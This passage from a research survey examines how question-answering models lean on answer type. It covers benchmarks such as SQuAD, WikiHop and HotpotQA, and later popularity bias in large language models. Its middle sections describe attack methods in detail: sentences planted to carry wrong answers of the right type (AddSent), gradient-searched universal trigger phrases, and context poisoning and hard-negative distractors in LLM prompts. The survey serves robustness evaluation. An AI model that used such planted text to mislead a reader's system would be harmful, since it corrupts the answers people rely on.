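| All | 77.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| First four | 44.6 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 49.1 |
| First two | 25.0 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 48.0 |
| First one | 14.9 | 23.8 | 12.5 | 47.5 |

A model can answer some SQuAD questions from a single word. One question asks, "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The accompanying paragraph, from the Wikipedia article on the film *Spectre*, says that hackers targeted Sony in November 2014 and contains no other expression of time. BiDAF answered "November 2014" both when it had the full question and when it had only the word "When".

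Such questions are a minority in SQuAD, where BiDAF's score falls by more than 60 points when only the first word of the question remains. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a reader on SQuAD passages with randomly assigned questions, so it had to learn to answer from the passage alone. Its F1 of 14.8 was almost the same as that of BiDAF with one word, though the comparison is rough because the readers differ. The first word alone therefore seems to add little on average, partly because "what" can ask for almost anything.

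The score of 44.6 with four words is harder to interpret because four words often reveal the type, as in "In what year did", but can also include a name or a verb that helps the model find the right sentence. Sugawara and colleagues accept this and count any question that BiDAF can answer from its opening as easy. The test could also understate how well a model can answer from the opening, since BiDAF was trained on complete questions, not fragments.

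On WikiHop, BiDAF scored almost as well with only the first word of the query (47.5) as with the whole query (49.3). A WikiHop query has the form "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first word names the relation, which determines the type of the answer. The rest identifies the person whose citizenship is in question, and including it raised the score by 1.8 points. The four-word result means little for WikiHop because its queries average only 3.6 words.

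### A dataset meant to make type useless

The WikiHop result is surprising because the dataset's designers tried to prevent it. In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) wanted *multi-hop* queries, which a reader can answer only by combining documents. They started from facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, such as that the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in India. They removed the last part of each fact (here, India) to make a query, and kept only queries whose answer does not appear in the article about the subject.

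To collect the documents, a program started at the subject's article and followed links to other articles, up to three documents deep. It recorded every entity of the right type as a possible answer. For example, according to one article, the Hanging Gardens are in Mumbai and overlook the Arabian Sea. The article on Mumbai mentions India, and the article on the Arabian Sea mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. All four countries become options, so a model that looks for any country has to guess. An average query has about 20 options and 14 documents.

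Welbl and colleagues then looked for other regularities that a model could exploit. The answer to most queries about a country was the United States, so they left out articles about the United States and capped each answer at 0.1% of the dataset. Some documents also made a particular answer likely whatever the query asked, as the article on London did for the United Kingdom. A rule that used only these pairings of document and answer was right 74.6% of the time. They discarded every query containing a pairing that occurred more than 20 times, which shrank the training set from about 528,000 queries to 44,000 and cut the rule's accuracy to 36.7%.

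A third rule picks the option that was most often correct for the same relation in training. Its accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 38.8%, close to the 42.9% of BiDAF, which reads all the documents. Random guessing gets 11.5%, and choosing the option that the documents mention most often does no better, at 10.6%. When Welbl and colleagues replaced the options with arbitrary markers, the rule's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing.

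This helps explain why one word is nearly enough. BiDAF can infer the answer's type from the relation, and it has learned in training which answers of that type are common. The documents may also help. A program collected them starting from the subject, so they contain information about the subject even when the query no longer names it.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, removed the documents entirely. Their model received only the query and the options, scored each option by how well it matched the query, and chose correctly for 59.7% of the development queries. Three systems that were designed for this kind of task and did read the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%, so the best of them gained about five points from reading.

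Chen and Durrett suggest that their model filters the options by type. One of their examples asks for the employer of someone named Navarro, and only one option, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organisation that could employ anybody. The options should all have been employers, but the dataset's construction accepted any expression that Wikidata had recorded as an answer to the same relation. This loose definition of a type may have let in the other options.

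Type filtering probably accounts for only part of the 59.7%. Sugawara and colleagues judged 60 WikiHop queries by hand and found three with just one candidate answer. They considered candidates in general, not mismatched options in particular, and the sample is small, but the result suggests that a single suitable option is rare. The rule based on common answers gets 38.8%, and a subject's name can also reveal the answer, as in "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai" for anyone who knows where Mumbai is. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their model may use other correlations, and their experiment doesn't separate them.

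### Questions about two paragraphs that need only one

HotpotQA is another multi-hop dataset, but people wrote its questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two linked Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that require both. In the standard test, a reader gets the two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors. A search program picks distractors whose wording resembles the question, without checking whether they mention anything of the type the question asks for.

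Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) give an example of the problem in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. A question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another gives the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without learning what the reserve protects.

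Min and colleagues tested how well a model that cannot connect paragraphs does with this strategy. They ran BERT on the question and one paragraph at a time. Each run produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, and the system returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such score. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time. Yang and colleagues had tried to make the test hard by excluding the 60% of multi-hop questions that a 2018 reading model answered with high confidence.

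People can also answer by choosing an entity of the type the question asks for. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 *bridge questions*, in which an entity such as the bonobo links the two paragraphs needed for the answer. Students who got all ten paragraphs scored 87.4, while another group, who did not get the paragraph that supplies the link, scored 82.1.

The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

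| What the question requires | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question is simple | 8% |
| Faulty or ambiguous answer | 4% |

Entity type explains most of the 35%. For example, one question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs had a government position, so a system can answer without using the film. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words starting from the question word (here "What government position was held"), the F1 of their one-paragraph system fell only from 67.1 to 52.1.

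These results do not hold for all of HotpotQA. It also has comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, and the one-paragraph system did little better than chance on those that need both paragraphs.

If weak distractors are the problem, stronger ones should help. Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs closest in wording to each question and kept the eight that their system ranked most likely to contain an answer. With these as distractors, the system's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. It fell to 40.7 when they first restricted the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of entity as the question's two original paragraphs. After they retrained the system on distractors chosen without the type restriction, its F1 recovered to 60.1 on distractors of that kind and 58.4 on the same-type ones.

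They conclude from the recovery that even these distractors are too weak. That is plausible, but the system still had no way to connect paragraphs, and about a third of bridge questions need only one paragraph however good the distractors are. Retraining may have taught it to answer those questions properly and, for the rest, to guess among two or three candidates of the right type. Either way, the drop shows that the original system depended on the distractors containing entities of the wrong type. Some later designers have used one-paragraph readers to build their datasets. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes using such a model to divide questions among the training, development and test sets.

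Chen and Durrett found that answer options make this shortcut more effective. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine entities, picked at random from the documents, to the right answer. Their model that read no documents chose correctly 68.0% of the time (chance is 10%), and a model that read the documents and was trained on the same options scored 70.0%. Random entities are mostly of the wrong type, so a model can eliminate many of them using only the question. Adding more random options lowered all the scores, but the model without documents stayed close to the others.

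### How a model learns to expect one kind of answer

Type can also mislead when the question gives little indication of it, because a model learns which kinds of answer are common. This expectation before any evidence is a *prior*. Its strength depends on the training data, and datasets differ a good deal in how many of their answers are people or places:

| Dataset | Answers that are persons | Answers that are locations | How the researchers counted |
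|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 12.9% | 4.4% | Software, on the development questions |
| NewsQA | 14.8% | 7.8% | Software, on questions with an answer |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 10% | 100 sampled questions |
| TriviaQA | about 30% | about 21% | 200 sampled questions |

The NewsQA figures come from Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016). For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues report shares of 32% and 23% among the 93% of answers that are titles of Wikipedia articles.

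Another set of figures is easy to misread as answer types. Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, report how many examples in four datasets involve a person or a location:

| Dataset (development questions) | Involve a person | Involve a location |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.3% | 27.8% |
| Quizbowl (a quiz competition) | 57.2% | 35.1% |
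| SQuAD | 9.6% | 29.3% |
| TriviaQA | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Their software looked for entities first in the answer, then in the question if the answer had none, and finally in the title of the source document. The figures therefore describe what the examples are about. In SQuAD, 29.3% of examples involve a location, but only 4.4% of answers are locations. In both tables, people are prominent in most of these datasets, and among the answers they outnumber locations in all four.

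A model picks up such a prior from ordinary training. Suppose that it learns a fixed bonus $b_t$, which it adds to the score of every span of type *t* before the softmax step. Training raises the total log-probability *L* of the correct answers, and the effect of a small change in the bonus is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_t} = \sum_i \left( y_{i,t} - P_i(t) \right)$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if the answer to question *i* has type *t* and 0 otherwise, and $P_i(t)$ is the total probability that the model gives to spans of that type. The bonus grows while the type's share of the training answers exceeds the average probability the model gives it, and settles when the two are equal.

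In HotpotQA, 30% of answers are persons and 10% are locations. If passages named equally many of each and nothing else told them apart, the model would learn to favor persons three to one, which amounts to adding ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score of every person's name. A clear cue such as "where" easily outweighs this bonus, but after a vague opening such as "which" or "name the", the bonus can decide between two candidates that otherwise score about the same. A real network has no separate bonus for each type, but it can represent the same preference in its parameters, and it can learn a different one for each kind of question. The extreme case is a preference for one particular name, as in the rule that picks WikiHop's most common answer for each relation.

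Like other shortcuts, the prior raises accuracy on a test that resembles the training data and lowers it when the mix of answers changes. For this reason, researchers later built TriviaQA-CP, a version of TriviaQA whose training and test questions ask for different types of answer.

Gor and colleagues found some signs of these preferences in real systems. Among examples involving a person, questions starting with "who" had about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer on Natural Questions and 1.4 times on Quizbowl, other things being equal. On TriviaQA the factor was 1.3, with weaker statistical support. If the person occurred more than twice in the training data, the odds rose 1.4-fold on Natural Questions and almost sevenfold on Quizbowl. This does not establish that a prior is the cause, because a "who" question also makes the expected answer type clearer than most questions do, and a system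 trained on several examples involving a person may have learned more about them.

Who-did-What is a cleaner case, because all its options are people, so a model cannot use type to choose among them. Kaushik and Lipton gave a model the question and the options, but replaced the rest of the passage with random words. It still chose correctly 41.8% of the time, compared with about 32% for guessing. They suspect that the model had memorised facts about particular people. With the real passage and a random question, the model scored 52.2%, even though the dataset was filtered to counter the strategies of picking the first or the most frequent person.

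### When matching the type is a fair method

Matching the type a question asks for is a legitimate step in answering, because the type is part of what the question means. Builders of older question-answering systems programmed this step deliberately, and Weissenborn and colleagues cite a 1999 system that used a similar heuristic to extract answers. When Sugawara and colleagues labelled the skills that questions require, they assumed that the answerer knows the type and asked what else is needed to choose among the candidates.

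On this view, the heuristic causes errors only when several entities share the type, and evidence from SQuAD gives the view some support. In a sample of 60 SQuAD questions labelled by Sugawara and colleagues, roughly a fifth had only one candidate answer, as the *Spectre* question does. For the rest, a reader needs more than the type. Kaushik and Lipton's reader scored 79.1 with both the passage and the question, 14.8 with the passage alone and 4.0 with the question alone, and they describe SQuAD as designed with unusual care.

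A second candidate does not force a model to understand the text, though, because the model may choose the candidate nearest the question's words, as happened with St. Kazimierz Church. Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. Researchers can therefore measure part of a question's difficulty by counting the entities of the right type, but difficulty also depends on where those entities appear in the text.

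Type matching can also fail when the only entity of the right type in the passage isn't the answer. The *Spectre* paragraph mentions that the production company "later issued a statement" but gives no date for it. If asked when the company issued the statement, a reader that returns the only date available would answer "November 2014", as it did for the hackers, when it should give no answer. Ordinary SQuAD questions could not expose this mistake, because every one has an answer in its paragraph. They also seldom expose the weakness for nearby words, since few paragraphs contain a wrong name of the right type in a sentence that closely resembles the question. To test for that weakness, researchers had to write such sentences and add them to the passages.

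## Planted entities of the right type

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used a program and crowd workers to produce such sentences for SQuAD. Their AddSent test adds one to the end of a paragraph. The added sentence resembles the question and contains a wrong answer of the type the question asks for, but it is about something else, so the correct answer does not change.

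### How the added-sentence test works

The procedure has four steps. One of Jia and Liang's examples is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the question's details. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. The question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
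2. It invents an answer. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one stock answer for each, so the program only has to identify the type of the correct answer. Here the stock answer is "Central Park".
3. It joins the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

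AddSent tries all the surviving versions, up to five, on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

Another question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in that game at age 38, and an ensemble of BiDAF readers (several copies that answer jointly) correctly answered with his name. Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", the name they used as the fake answer when the correct answer was a person.

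Counting shared words does not explain this error, because Elway's sentence contains both "Super Bowl XXXIII" and "38". But it does not describe him as a quarterback, while the planted sentence has that word right before the name. The altered details probably did little to prevent the error, since a network represents words such as "37" and "38" by similar lists of numbers. Jia and Liang call this weakness *overstability*, meaning that a model treats two sentences as equivalent when a small change has given them different meanings.

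### Scores of models and people

Jia and Liang ran 16 published models on 1,000 SQuAD development questions. They had not used 12 of the models while designing the test. The scores are F1:

| Who answered | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble (best on the original) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
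| Mnemonic Reader (best on the altered paragraphs) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Crowd workers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column understates the accuracy of both models and workers, because answering up to five versions of a question gives them up to five chances to get it wrong. Only 27.3% of the workers' new errors came from the planted sentence. In the middle column, which is fairer, the models lost about 29 points on average and the workers about three.

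Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely. When a model answered a question exactly right on the original paragraph but wrong on the altered one, its new answer came from the planted sentence 96.6% of the time. The models were more likely to stay correct when the question repeated a run of words from the original paragraph. For the BiDAF ensemble, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing a word or two leaves the planted sentence with little in common with the question.

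### What the test isolates

The planted sentence contains an answer of the right type, shares words with the question and comes last in the paragraph. A lower score therefore shows that a model often fails to check whether a sentence is about the subject of the question, but not which of these cues misled the model.

Position seems to matter least. Jia and Liang tested a variant that put the added sentence at the beginning and changed the stock answers, for example from "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage". BiDAF scored 34.3 on this variant and 34.8 on the usual version, AddSent. Position did matter after BiDAF had trained on paragraphs with added sentences. It then scored 70.4 on AddSent but only 39.2 on the variant. Jia and Liang suggest that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual stock answers.

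Words shared with the question can lower a model's score even without a planted answer. In a test called AddAny, a program searched for the ten words, drawn from common words and the question itself, that would most hurt a particular model's performance. The resulting sequences were gibberish, but they cut the average F1 of the four models from 75.7 to 6.7. When the program could use only common words, the average fell to 46.1. The sequences were tuned to one model and did less harm to others, usually leaving a score between 45 and 61.

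The missing control is a planted sentence with the same wording but an answer of the wrong type. One example hints at what it might show. Given the question of how Kenya curbs corruption and the planted sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption," BiDAF answered "corruption". That doesn't make sense as an answer to a "how" question, so in this case the shared words were enough to mislead the model.

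A check by Sugawara and colleagues helps establish that the planted sentence draws models away from the correct one. Their BiDAF reader had an F1 of 50.4 on AddSent with the full passage and 81.1 when it received only the sentence that shares the most words with the question. (The first score is higher than the 34.3 that Jia and Liang report for BiDAF, probably because Sugawara and colleagues scored all 3,560 examples separately and did not take the worst version of each question.)

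The score of 81.1 covers only the 65.7% of questions whose answer is in the most similar sentence. The reader scored 58.2 on those questions when given the full passage, so removing the other sentences gained about 23 points, not 31. On ordinary SQuAD, removing the other sentences gained only about two points, from 80.6 to 82.8, so most of the 23 points must be due to the planted sentences. On the remaining third of the AddSent questions, whose answers are not in the most similar sentence, the reader scored 35.5.

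The added sentence also supplies a second candidate answer. In Sugawara and colleagues' hand-labelled samples, only about 6% of AddSent questions had a single candidate, compared with roughly a fifth of SQuAD questions, so type alone is rarely enough to answer an AddSent question.

### Fixed phrases that attract answers

A planted sentence that does not depend on the question would remove most of the overlap in wording. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for single phrases that make a model give a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of any SQuAD paragraph. They chose the wrong answer for each kind of question in advance, such as "New York" for "where" questions, and used a program to search for the words to put around it.

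The program starts with a filler word repeated several times. It then searches for replacements that make the chosen answer more probable across a batch of examples, using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. The resulting phrases mix the chosen name with punctuation, question words and unrelated words.

Wallace and colleagues counted a success only when BiDAF returned exactly the planted answer. They also swapped in a different answer and left the rest of the phrase as it was:

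| Question | Planted answer | Success | Swapped answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Donald Trump | 48.3% | Jeff Dean | 40.8% |
| When | January 2014 | 44.0% | April 2015 | 45.3% |
| Where | New York | 46.7% | Los Angeles | 49.2% |

Which name was planted made little difference, so a preference for famous names can't explain much of the effect. The planted name succeeded much less often without the surrounding words.

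The clearest evidence about type comes from reducing each question to its question word. Given only "who", "when" or "where", BiDAF returned the planted answer every time. Given the full question, it did so slightly less than half the time, so the rest of the question often led it to a different answer. An entity's having the right type and a suitable context is therefore enough for BiDAF to choose it when nothing else in the question counts against it.

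Some of the effect is specific to one network. On three other readers, the phrases for these three kinds of question succeeded between 4% and 31% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the phrases work merely because they contain words that often appear next to answers, as "because" does for "why" questions. Phrases assembled from such words did only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

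### Quiz questions that suggest the wrong type

A writer can also mislead a model through the question, by making it expect the wrong type. In *Trick Me If You Can*, also from 2019, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues asked Quizbowl enthusiasts to write questions that people could answer but computers could not. An interface showed each writer a model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced it, so they could revise the question until the model failed. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. The models had no passage to read and relied on past quiz questions.

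In a sample of 100 questions, 7% contained "entity-type distractors", clues that lead a model to the wrong type of answer. One question begins by describing a man who "was edited to appear in the film 'Contact'", which suggests an actor. It ends by asking for the American president who played the saxophone on *The Arsenio Hall Show*. The model had seen the saxophone clue in training with the answer Bill Clinton, but it answered with the actor Don Cheadle. A system that only distinguishes persons from places and dates would not detect this error, because both men are persons.

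People did not find the new questions harder. Experienced players answered 89.7% of them correctly and 84.2% of ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. One neural model's accuracy fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the first batch of new ones. Misleading entity types can account for only a small part of that drop, since 38% of the sampled questions reworded familiar clues, 26% used clues the models had never seen, and 25% required several steps of reasoning.

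### Pretrained readers on the added-sentence test

Models that learn from large amounts of general text before they train on SQuAD do better on AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT. The table compares their exact-match scores with those of Sugawara and colleagues' BiDAF:

| Reader | SQuAD | AddSent | Loss |
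|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.9 | 42.6 | 25.3 |
| ELECTRA, 14 million parameters | 78.2 | 54.0 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA, 110 million parameters | 85.5 | 68.9 | 16.6 |

In 29.9% of its errors, the small model gave an answer of the right type but picked the wrong entity. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute 20.7% of its errors to the planted sentences. This is much less than Jia and Liang's 96.6%, but their error total includes errors the model would have made anyway and answers that were only partly right.

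Training the larger model on a mixture that included AddSent examples raised its AddSent score to 88.4. This is weak evidence that it learned to check which entity a sentence is about, because the retrained BiDAF also did well until the stock answers and the position of the added sentence changed. The AddSent examples are altered SQuAD development questions, which may be why the model's score on the ordinary development questions rose too, to 90.0.

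### Same-type distractors in language-model prompts

Large language models often work from many retrieved documents at once, and some of these may be about similar entities. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, gave models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) in all. Exactly one record answered the question, for example "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", about a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The other 299 came in four kinds. The table gives the number of correct answers out of the number of calls that went through:

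| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 51 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Other facts from the same fictional world | 36 of 36 | 60 of 60 |
| The same statement about other characters | 32 of 36 | 58 of 60 |
| The same statement about characters with the same surname | 32 of 32 | 59 of 60 |

The third kind is the closest to AddSent. Every record names a character's castle in the same words, so the type and wording always fit and only the character's name distinguishes the records. Claude's four errors are the only statistically significant drop in the table. In those four cases it also cited the wrong record, while GPT-4.1 always cited the right one, even when its answer was wrong.

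These numbers are too small to rank the four kinds. Records with the same surname should have been at least as confusing as those about other characters, but they did less harm, which may be chance. About a third of the calls to Claude failed, possibly on the harder prompts. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, scored about 85% on the third kind, but only 72 of its 1,840 calls succeeded. The characters are from popular fiction, so the models may already have known the answers.

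Ghaffari and colleagues explain in general terms why many distractors are worse than one. If each distractor has a probability *q* of scoring too low to interfere with the right record, and the scores are independent, the probability that all *N* distractors are harmless is $q^N$. For *q* = 0.999, that is 90% with 100 distractors and 74% with 300. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the right record's lead must grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$ to keep accuracy constant.

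Only distractors with a real chance of winning count towards *N*, so a few entities of the right type in similar sentences could do more harm than hundreds of unrelated ones. The formula is a rough guide, because the attention scores that Ghaffari and colleagues measured in two small models did not follow a bell curve and, with 100 distractors, were not independent.

They also ran a test with random codes, which a model cannot know in advance. Gemma 3 4B had to find a secret code in a text with 20, 50 or 100 other sentences. When the other sentences gave codes in the same format under a different label, such as "backup code", the model was right every time. When the other sentences repeated the one about the secret code with only the number changed, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%.

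Ghaffari and colleagues read this as the effect of confusable distractors. But if only the number differs, nothing in the text marks one code as the right one, and the model can only guess. A further run with 50 distractor sentences, of which some were such copies, fits this reading:

| Copies with a different number | Accuracy (15 trials) | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
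| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The result with different labels is therefore the useful one. When the label showed which code to return, a hundred wrong codes of the right type did not mislead even a small model, but real documents seldom mark the right answer so clearly.

*Sieve and Sage* (2026) altered one document in a set of retrieved documents. This lowered a language model's accuracy across datasets, with clear drops when the altered document conflicted with the answer or was written to mislead. In another version, the altered document kept the correct entity but negated the statement about it. A model that ignores the negation may still return that entity, and its answer would count as correct.

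The position of a distractor can matter more for language models than it did for BiDAF. *NanoKnow* gave a small language model one passage containing the answer and one or more distractors, which were passages that a search program ranked highly but that lacked the answer. The model did worse with more distractors. It did best when the answer passage was next to the question, and moving that passage closer helped only if no distractor was between it and the question.

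### Whether reasoning models resist better

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could in principle check each candidate against the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them with added text that did not help to answer the question. It was a random document, an unrelated chat history or a *hard negative*, a misleading passage that a language model had written for that particular question. These are the scores on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions:

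| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |

Reasoning does not make a model immune, but the size of the effect varies greatly. On MultihopRAG, another multi-hop set, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. On the SealQA questions, Gemini lost less than two points.

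Lee and colleagues also found that the models wrote longer reasoning and were less accurate when the added text more closely resembled the question. They conclude that the models mistake similar text for useful information and spend effort on it. The longer reasoning may not cause the errors, since a confusing passage could lead to both.

These results do not establish whether reasoning models resist planted entities better than other models do. The hard negatives did not have to contain a wrong entity of the right type. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, made only two errors in 60 on Ghaffari and colleagues' records about other characters, but finding one record is much easier than answering a multi-hop question. All these models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. A direct test would run one model with reasoning on and off on the same planted names,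 but neither group reports doing this.

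## Preferring famous names in large language models

The planted phrases that misled BiDAF worked about as well with the name Jeff Dean as with Donald Trump. BiDAF took its answers from a passage and had little information about either man. A large language model's training data contains far more text about Trump than about Dean. The model may have learned more facts about famous entities and so answer questions about them more accurately, but it may also give a famous name when a less famous one is correct.

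A language model can make more errors on questions about obscure people and places because it never learned the facts or because it prefers famous names. Only the preference for famous names is an entity bias. A model that never learned who designed an obscure building will get that question wrong even if fame has no influence on its choice. Showing a bias therefore requires an experiment that keeps the question fixed and changes how famous the wrong answers are.

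### What models know about famous entities

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that language models learn facts about popular entities much more easily than facts about rare ones, and that larger models improve most on the popular ones. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models answer questions about an entity more accurately the more visits its Wikipedia page gets.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested newer models without using set questions. They asked each model to list every fact it knew about an entity, and another language model compared the list with the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these documents support, and recall is the share of the facts in the documents that the model stated. They estimated popularity from the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata and drew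 200 entities from each of three tiers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7 | 74.5 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4 | 27.7 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
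| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1 | 53.3 | 54.2 |

GPT-5.4 stated many more facts about the most popular entities, but its statements were almost equally accurate in all three tiers. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures in the top tier, and Llama 4 Scout stated few of the facts in any tier. The prompt may explain part of the difference in recall, because it told the models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 about less popular ones.

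Recall also depends on how readily a model states facts it has learned. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people but for at most 16 of 100 entities of any other type. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that training made it cautious about people. Their tests included only entities with a substantial Wikipedia article and at least ten Wikidata statements, so they left out the most obscure entities, for which the gap is probably larger. They ran the popularity experiment in June 2026, so it did not include models released later that year.

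An error about an obscure entity need not involve a famous name. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the well-known architect Bruce Goff, which the reference documents contradict. The model may have filled a gap in its knowledge with a famous name. But another model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 instead of 1970, an error that fame can hardly explain. Lists of facts can't measure how often a model prefers a famous name to the right one, because the model never has to choose between them.

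### Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong answers

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* presents PopMCQ, a multiple-choice test in which the model must choose an answer. Of its 12,210 questions, 9,584 come from the EntityQuestions dataset, 1,050 from Natural Questions, 874 from MuSiQue and 702 from WebQuestions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers of varying fame. A fixed rule then picked three of them to appear with the correct answer, in random order.

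An option's popularity score is based on its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. Within each question, the most viewed option scores 1, the others score in proportion to their views, and an option without a page scores 0. As a check, the researchers compared page views with how readily each model would produce the name unprompted. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest.

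Each question appears in six versions, which differ in how the rule picks the distractors:

| Version | Options other than the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Three candidates at random |
| Popular trap | The three most famous candidates, all more famous than the answer |
| Gradient | One very famous, one less so and one less still, all more famous than the answer |
| Direct contest | The most famous candidate and two of medium fame |
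| Reverse control | Three candidates less famous than the answer |
| None of the above | The most famous candidate and the two least famous; "None of the above" is the correct answer |

The researchers ran 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. Besides accuracy, they used three main measures. The *high-popularity rate* is how often the model picks one of the two most famous of the four options. The *popularity gap* is the popularity score of the model's pick minus that of the correct answer, averaged over all questions. The third measure is the Spearman rank correlation between whether the pick is correct and how popular it is. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the model's popular picks tend to be wrong.

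These are the averages over all 22 models and four datasets:

| Version | Accuracy | High-popularity rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5% | 46.4% | −0.29 |
| Popular trap | 43.8% | 53.6% | −0.88 |
| Gradient | 42.4% | 49.4% | −0.75 |
| Direct contest | 40.1% | 48.6% | −0.57 |
| Reverse control | 43.3% | 55.9% | +0.19 |
| None of the above | 14.5% | 56.3% | −0.48 |

The researchers conclude that language models systematically prefer famous wrong answers. Their main evidence is the popular trap, where DeepSeek-V2-Lite reached a correlation of −0.89 and a high-popularity rate of 66% on MuSiQue. They add that the bias hardly weakens with model size, since the correlation was −0.90 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and −0.85 for the largest. They propose a correction, PopDebias, that lowers the probability of popular options.

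The paper's opening example is less striking than it looks. The correct answer to one MuSiQue question is Marie de' Medici, who has a popularity score of 0.356, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, who scores 1. The model gave Marguerite a probability of only 27.6%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options.

### Results that follow from the design

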